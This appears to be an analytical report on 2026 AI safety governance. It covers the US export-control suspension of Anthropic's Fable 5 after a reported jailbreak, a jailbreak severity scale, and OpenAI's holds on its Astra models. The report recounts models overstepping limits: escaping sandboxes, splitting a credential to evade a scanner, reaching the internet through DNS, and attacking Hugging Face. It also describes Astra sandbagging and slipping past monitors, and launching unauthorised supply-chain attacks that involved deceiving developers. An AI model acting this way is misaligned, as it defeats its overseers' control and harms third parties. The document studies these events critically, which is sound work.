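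Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made American customers feel the effects of an order that did not cover them. But the practical explanation is convincing for the first night and still somewhat convincing after that. Within two weeks Anthropic could have checked the documents of a few large American companies, but those companies also employ foreign nationals, whom they would have had to keep from using the models.

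Commerce partly relented on 26 June, though Fable 5 remained unavailable. In a second letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

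Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A power company that had just regained access to Mythos 5 could not tell from these terms what would make it lose access again.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which customers had access afterwards |
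|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce imposed the licence requirement | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted listed organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models | No immediate change |
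| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Fable 5: the public, worldwide |

Mythos 5 returned more slowly than Fable 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad, even though the licence requirement had ended.

The shutdown also disrupted Anthropic's most specific launch promise, that subscribers could use Fable 5 within their paid plans until 22 June. They lost the last ten days of that period. When the model came back, Anthropic included it in most paid plans until 7 July, but only for up to half a subscriber's weekly usage limit.

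### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Commerce cited two provisions, which the law firm's analysis in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

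- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The Export Administration Regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The department had sent such letters before, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The second provision concerns particular countries, but the order required a licence for foreigners from every country, whatever they wanted the model for.

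It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

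Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends it huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that computers run. Such reconstruction is difficult but possible, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export. The comparison supports Anthropic's position, though the company has said that distillation of its models happens on an industrial scale.

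The department had a stronger case about Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably does release the technology.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the law protects the free flow of informational material. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, while the case was still pending.

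Congress also questioned how Commerce had made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy would have helped review an ordinary licence application. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to all of them.

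### The reported bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which was a Glasswing partner and also sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Reddie, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials.

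An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed. Bove, citing Politico, also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Anthropic therefore knew of the concern and chose to keep selling the model.

Anthropic's main defence was that less capable models could do what Fable 5 had done. When its staff gave them the same problems, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models. On this evidence, an attacker gained nothing from bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that they could not get more easily from other models.

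Anthropic's comparison is good evidence against the claim that the outputs in Amazon's report were dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique that produced them. If the researchers tried the technique only on easy flaws, weaker models would match the results even if the technique could also have made the model do harder work. Anthropic said the technique had exposed none of the model's unique abilities, and the comparison supports this only for the reported cases.

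Anthropic's first account was also less complete than its second. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, described a demonstration involving a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until 30 June, when it said that the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". But in a July post about its safeguards, the company listed writing exploits among the high-risk tasks that Fable 5 should refuse. By Anthropic's own rules, the safeguards had missed at least one answer they were meant to block, even if that answer was harmless because so many other models could give it.

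### The reasons officials gave

Officials gave several explanations for the order, and each implied a different condition for ending it. The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June cited the jailbreak, which Anthropic could address by fixing its safeguards. The same official also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not meet that condition by building a new classifier. Two weeks later the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, which made the company's attitude part of the problem.

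Kessler gave a more formal reason in July, telling the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, was responsible for the evaluation.

Outsiders had no such evaluation to examine. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's account, not CAISI's. If CAISI already held that view on 12 June, it is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account, but CAISI may have tested the safeguards only afterwards. According to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research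 and advocacy group, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This distrust may help explain why a disagreement about one jailbreak escalated so quickly, though officials did not cite the Pentagon dispute as a reason for the order.

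Outside commentators were divided about the order. The Center for AI Safety reasonably argued that Fable 5 might be dangerous enough to justify intervention if people could easily bypass its safeguards, since Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without them. But one narrow bypass does not establish that the safeguards were easy to bypass. Reddie, who directs a security research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, considered export controls a blunt tool. He also thought that requiring models to be impossible to jailbreak might rule out useful frontier models altogether.

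A later independent test supports Anthropic's claims about its safeguards. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Fable 5 held, while those on two competitors' models broke for under $300 each. By then Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the result is weaker evidence about the version that Commerce restricted.

### What Anthropic had said about jailbreaks

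Anthropic had warned customers at launch that its safeguards would sometimes fail. VKTR's coverage of the release reported that the company admitted completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It planned to ensure that any jailbreak would be narrow or require extensive resources to find, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring.

Amazon's finding fitted that forecast, since it was narrow and no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also said it would "move quickly" to update its defences if someone published a universal jailbreak, and it responded to Amazon's lesser finding with a new classifier in less than three weeks. By its own standard, Anthropic had no reason to withdraw the model.

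But a forecast that jailbreaks will happen does not establish how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer suspends a model, and Anthropic had never set that threshold. It could say that Amazon's finding fell below any sensible threshold, and it was probably right, but it had no published threshold that the government had accepted.

Anthropic argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. This is true if the standard covers every capable model, since all of them have such weaknesses. But the government could have meant a more limited standard, under which a narrow jailbreak matters only if the model's hidden abilities exceed those of any other model on sale. Few models met that description in June. Commerce never published its standard, so nobody could tell which one it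 was applying.

Anthropic had called that month for the government to have the power to stop a release, but it wanted Congress to create that power through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department instead used a confidential letter and had not told Anthropic its specific concern.

### The safety margin and the new classifier

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier with help from the government. Anthropic's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests by how useful they would be to an attacker. Anthropic published four categories in July:

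| Category | Examples | Intended response from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
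| Benign | Debugging; installing patches; investigating a break-in | Allow, with occasional mistakes |

The blocking in the third row is mostly deliberate. The classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". For example, if a hospital programmer asks Fable 5 to look for common flaws in a booking system, the classifier may block the request because it looks somewhat like the first step of an attack, even though it is useful and many other models could handle it. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

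A wide margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may receive only an answer like the one the programmer wanted. A jailbreak that unblocks a particular harmful task is more serious, and a universal jailbreak is worse still. Anthropic placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the mildest group.

The company said the new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that got through lacked the detail an attacker would need. The figure does not measure how well the classifier would work against someone who knew about the fix and changed their approach.

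The fix made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic's table of uses counts as benign. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so customers could not weigh the extra interruptions against the 99 percent figure.

The Commerce Department restricted who could have Mythos 5. Approved users have the model with the cyber safeguards lifted, so the new classifier cannot be the reason it came back. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, the president's executive order had set up a voluntary system for sharing models before release and had not required approval.

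Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Mayer Brown recounts that, on the day of the partial approval, another AI company said it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

### Four promises to the government

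Anthropic published four commitments to the US government when it announced the return of Fable 5:

1. **Early access.** Government testers will receive models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them.
2. **Sharing information.** Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test its fixes, and show them its threat reports before publication. It will also join a government clearinghouse for software flaws.
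3. **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power.
4. **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Only the fourth has produced much that outsiders can see. Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in July, and an industry body it co-founded proposed a similar one in November. These are progress on one part of the promised standard, but neither is a full standard for securing and evaluating models.

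The first promise is harder to assess. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* names three organisations that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release: the UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR. None is a US agency. CAISI or an intelligence agency may have tested the model privately, so the list doesn't establish whether Anthropic kept its promise for that release.

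Anthropic could be keeping the second and third promises in full without the public knowing, because they mostly concern private exchanges with officials. Their wording would also make a breach hard to prove, because Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant", set no deadline for reporting them, and did not say how much computing power it would provide.

Anthropic may have promised the government more than it published. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not elaborate. In the public version of the commitment, Anthropic lets officials test a model before release but does not promise to wait for their approval or to delay the release if they find a problem.

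### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.2

Anthropic had said it would refine the classifier to reduce false alarms, and it did so over the following months. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60 percent and biology blocks down about 40 percent.

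That would mean about 40 cybersecurity blocks a month for a customer who had been getting 100. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers have become better at telling attackers from programmers. But a developer can also reduce blocks by shrinking the safety margin. To tell which happened, an outsider would also need to know how many harmful requests each version let through.

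Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, not with the Fable 5 it first released in June. Customers therefore cannot tell from the figure whether they now face more interruptions than before the government intervened.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the June dispute on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with feedback from Glasswing partners, after announcing the project with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

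Whoever rates a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for work at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
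- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work scores 0.

Adding the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. This prevents a company from reducing a rating it finds embarrassing. If the capability gain is 0, the rating is 0 regardless of the other three axes.

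Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model at that time and it had found the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A technique that found only this flaw would score 0 for breadth, which lowers the total, but reviewers could raise the final level because a new critical flaw in such common software is dangerous by itself.

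If somebody uses a jailbreak to make a current model find Log4Shell, the rating is 0, because every security scanner already detects it and the attacker gains nothing. The model has done the same thing in both cases. The rule against lowering a score does not prevent the 0 rating, because it applies only within one assessment, and a later assessment starts again with the tools available on that date.

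The Amazon finding would probably rate 0 as well. If eight weaker models could write the same exploit demonstration and others could find the same flaws, there was no capability gain. Anthropic would naturally prefer a scale that produces this answer, but the principle is sound, since a safeguard achieves little by withholding what everyone can already get. However, the most important score depends on which other models the reviewer chooses for comparison and whether the demonstrated examples reflect the technique's full reach. In June, outsiders had too little evidence on both points.

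The moving baseline also means that when a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models rate as less severe on this scale, even though attackers as a group are better off.

#### What a high rating would require

No level on the scale commits a developer to withdraw a model. In its July draft, Anthropic explains how to rate a jailbreak but assigns no response to any rating. In its June announcement, however, Anthropic said that for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it "will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". It also promised that a team would watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

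"Mitigations" could include switching the model off, and Anthropic might well do that in such an emergency. But Anthropic would also meet its commitment if it only started training a new classifier while the attacks continued. The commitment takes effect only once someone has confirmed the severity, and Anthropic names no outside body to do that. A hospital or bank that depends on Fable 5 still can't tell which finding would lead Anthropic to suspend it, and the government has not said what would lead it to intervene again.

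#### Whether other companies use it

There is little sign that any other developer has adopted Anthropic's scale, but it has attracted attention in the security industry. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the CVSS, which security teams have used to score software flaws for two decades, and says practitioners should watch the new scale closely.

The nearest thing to adoption is the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents "strikingly similar", though it could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the new one. The forum uses nearly the same four axes, scores each from 0 to 3, and measures capability gain against the tools attackers already have. It adds that a jailbreak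 scoring 0 may still do harm, and that companies should handle it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

If the founding members adopted it, a developer and an official could at least start from the same rating the next time someone reported a bypass. They have not yet done so. The forum is taking comments on the first version until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

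## OpenAI's holds on GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI held back several models in 2026, apparently without a government order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market. Only one of these holds had a clear basis in its Preparedness Framework, and it came after OpenAI found in August that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI decided when to resume in every case.

| What OpenAI held back | When, in 2026 | How the hold ended |
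|---|---|---|
| Staff use of a long-running research model | Before 20 July | OpenAI restored limited use with new monitoring |
| Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, after the July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI tightened security and monitoring |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI put new security requirements in place |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 7 August | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and began the release on 3 September |
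| Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI fixed flaws that its own agents had found |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead |

### A research model that evaded its limits

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access, and the model began doing things that the company's tests had not caught.

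In one exercise, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then submitted its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

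In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment because of incidents like these. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Such a monitor might catch the credential trick, in which each step could look acceptable by itself.

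Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gave no figures. It judged all the misses to be of low severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out, which an outside reviewer might have rated as more severe.

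OpenAI did not connect this pause to the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 of the framework requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI described this use as limited and did not give the model's rating. The company seems to have relied on its own judgement both to pause access and to restore it. It restored limited access several weeks before it published its account, so outsiders could not raise concerns about the new monitor before staff resumed using the model.

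### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July led to a much broader pause. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. More than 1,000 agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

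OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. If so, the attack is less informative about the risk from customers than about the risk from OpenAI's own research, where staff sometimes need to turn safeguards off.

OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the affected work item by item. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause on 18 August and said that the company's largest planned training run was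 still on hold.

The framework did not clearly require this pause. Its commitment to halt development applies when a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. If the model involved in the attack was Critical, as Nathan Calvin of Encode suggested, the commitment applied to it.

Sam Altman presented the decision as keeping an old promise. He wrote on X that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But that promise leaves OpenAI to judge when capabilities are ahead. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

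### The August finding

On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights.

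According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. This is the clearest link between the framework and any of the holds. But OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra, even though it had not yet written the Critical standard that the framework requires before development can continue.

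OpenAI could defend this by arguing that the duty to halt did not yet apply, since it had found only that Astra might be Critical. It could also argue that the controls it listed on 7 August were the missing standard, in which case the halt could have ended almost as soon as it began. Both arguments fit the text of the framework, which lets OpenAI end a halt by writing the standard itself.

On 18 August, OpenAI described a new monitoring system in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity with every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. A significant number of Astra projects were still paused that day while staff moved them to more secure systems.

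OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Unlike most of OpenAI's promises that summer, this rule is precise enough for an outsider to compare with later events.

OpenAI restarted the largest training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. It said it had put the new safety and security requirements in place, but it kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

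### Two ways to be Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- discover and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for many well-protected critical systems in actual use, with no human help
- devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI did not specify which test Astra had met, but its description of the finding resembles the first.

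OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra might have encountered some of those flaws in training, so the company built another test set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the tests.

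Experts then had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which provided stronger evidence for the first test. In the browser, it built a series of exploits that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI called the assessments expert-led without explaining how much the experts helped. These points could have given OpenAI a reason to keep the High rating if it had wanted one. A Critical rating might attract some buyers, but it also brought extra obligations and delayed OpenAI's most important product.

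OpenAI ran the V8 tests with the reduced safeguards of Daybreak Blue. Astra was less dominant on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, where it scored 42.4 percent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

### How OpenAI decided the safeguards were enough

OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in the same post as its decision that the model was safe to release. It wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's test for release. It began releasing the model two days later.

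The post also said that the safeguards had to robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or to carry out whole attacks, and had to quickly detect and contain dangerous actions that the model took by itself. These requirements were the closest thing to a Critical standard that customers could read when Astra went on sale. They included no threshold for passing, and OpenAI published them together with the conclusion that Astra had passed.

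#### Resistance to jailbreaks

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about a fifth as often as Sol.

The comparison somewhat favors Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and these better test whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI also reported improvement against attackers that adapted over several turns.

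OpenAI ran these tests without its production classifiers, so customers should find Astra harder to jailbreak than these results suggest. But a fixed set of prompts cannot show how long a skilled person would need to jailbreak it. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested this on earlier models. In April it found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

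On 1 September, OpenAI was still running a new round of its own attacks on Astra's safeguards. Two days later, it reported in the system card that it had done new rounds of automated testing.

#### Actions the user did not authorise

OpenAI's tests of Astra's own behaviour gave better results than its jailbreak tests. The percentages below come from OpenAI's tests, several of which it built after the attack on Hugging Face.

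| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked planted targets outside a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended, potentially harmful result in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |

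The planted targets, only two services, tested whether a model would cheat when it could not solve its assigned problem, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Astra never attacked them and solved 1.3 percent of the problems legitimately. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48 percent in what appears to be the same test, perhaps with different settings. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that finding no failures in these tests did not establish reliability elsewhere.

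The system card also reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes get past monitors while carrying out sabotage. These results make the good scores harder to trust. Weaker monitoring also bears directly on whether Astra met OpenAI's second requirement, which depends on detecting bad actions quickly.

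OpenAI replied in the system card that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol overall. Transformer was more worried, because Astra is unusually good at recognising tests and might behave well to pass them. The LessWrong essay *GPT-6 Astra* welcomes the broader monitoring but objects to using scores on mundane tasks to support general claims about alignment, and it criticises Anthropic for the same practice.

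The objection that a model may recognise tests is strongest for the zeros in the table, since a model that spots a trap can avoid it. Astra still worked around warnings in 19 percent of runs, which suggests that it was not hiding all its bad behaviour from OpenAI, though that result is hardly reassuring by itself.

### Who received the advanced functions

On 3 September, OpenAI began giving a limited set of organisations access to Astra. It planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. This version could help with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but it blocked requests to create exploits, according to Android Central.

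A small group of "alpha testers" received the advanced cyber functions first. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. They included the US government and companies in OpenAI's verified access programme, but OpenAI would not name them. OpenAI had published no criteria for joining the group, so a hospital or power company that was left out could not check whether it qualified.

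OpenAI said access through Daybreak Blue would follow once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". It gave no date or test, so it had not broken its promise when Blue customers were still waiting for access in November.

The restrictions also affected customers who were not doing security work. OpenAI warned that its monitor might stop harmless tasks, especially long ones. People using ChatGPT or the Codex coding tool might be able to review the action and continue, but API tasks would stop. Excessive refusals can also hurt defenders in an emergency. Forlini reports that Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open-source model to respond to the July attack because Anthropic's models refused to help.

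### What the UK institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release and found that it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In most of its own tests of unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI had found that Astra took such actions less often than those models.

In the institute's simulations, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2 percent of runs, Eastern Eye reports. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers, posted comments from fake accounts and tried to insert malicious code into open-source projects.

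Astra sometimes continued even after the institute had told it that only targets on an approved list were allowed. In some runs it recognised that an action was outside its permission but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute noted that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation, but still considered these actions failures to follow instructions.

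Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI's planted-target test covered attacks on two nearby services during a hard puzzle, while the institute gave Astra a much wider range of possible victims. The institute also counted completed attacks, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to attack. Even so, the institute's findings weaken OpenAI's general statement that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope.

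The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the results cannot show whether the released model's monitors and classifiers would have stopped the attacks. OpenAI's claim that they would was central to its case for releasing the model. When Astra launched, Transformer mentioned an institute test in a similar environment, so OpenAI probably knew of at least some of the findings before it gave customers access.

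### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got onto the internet during training. It exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

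The alert met OpenAI's 30-minute target from August, but the response apparently did not. If this was the highest-priority kind of alert, staff should have paused the run within half an hour unless they had established that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also wrote in August that it designed its network controls so that a single compromise would not give a model access to the internet. Either the design did not work or OpenAI had not yet applied it to this run.

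OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Eastern Eye, citing The Washington Post, reported that the pause would last until OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place. The framework may have required some of this, since models rated Critical need adequate safeguards during development. However, the research model's rating is not public.

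The pause does not seem to have affected customers who already had Astra. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. OpenAI was therefore putting a released Critical model to a new use while it considered its research environment too insecure for its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing both. It had sent teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. The company said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the agents had found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and further restricted network access.

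This test was demanding in one respect, because capable attackers had a chance to find real flaws, and they found some. The company concluded only that it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route might remain, and the research model described in July had spent an hour looking for one.

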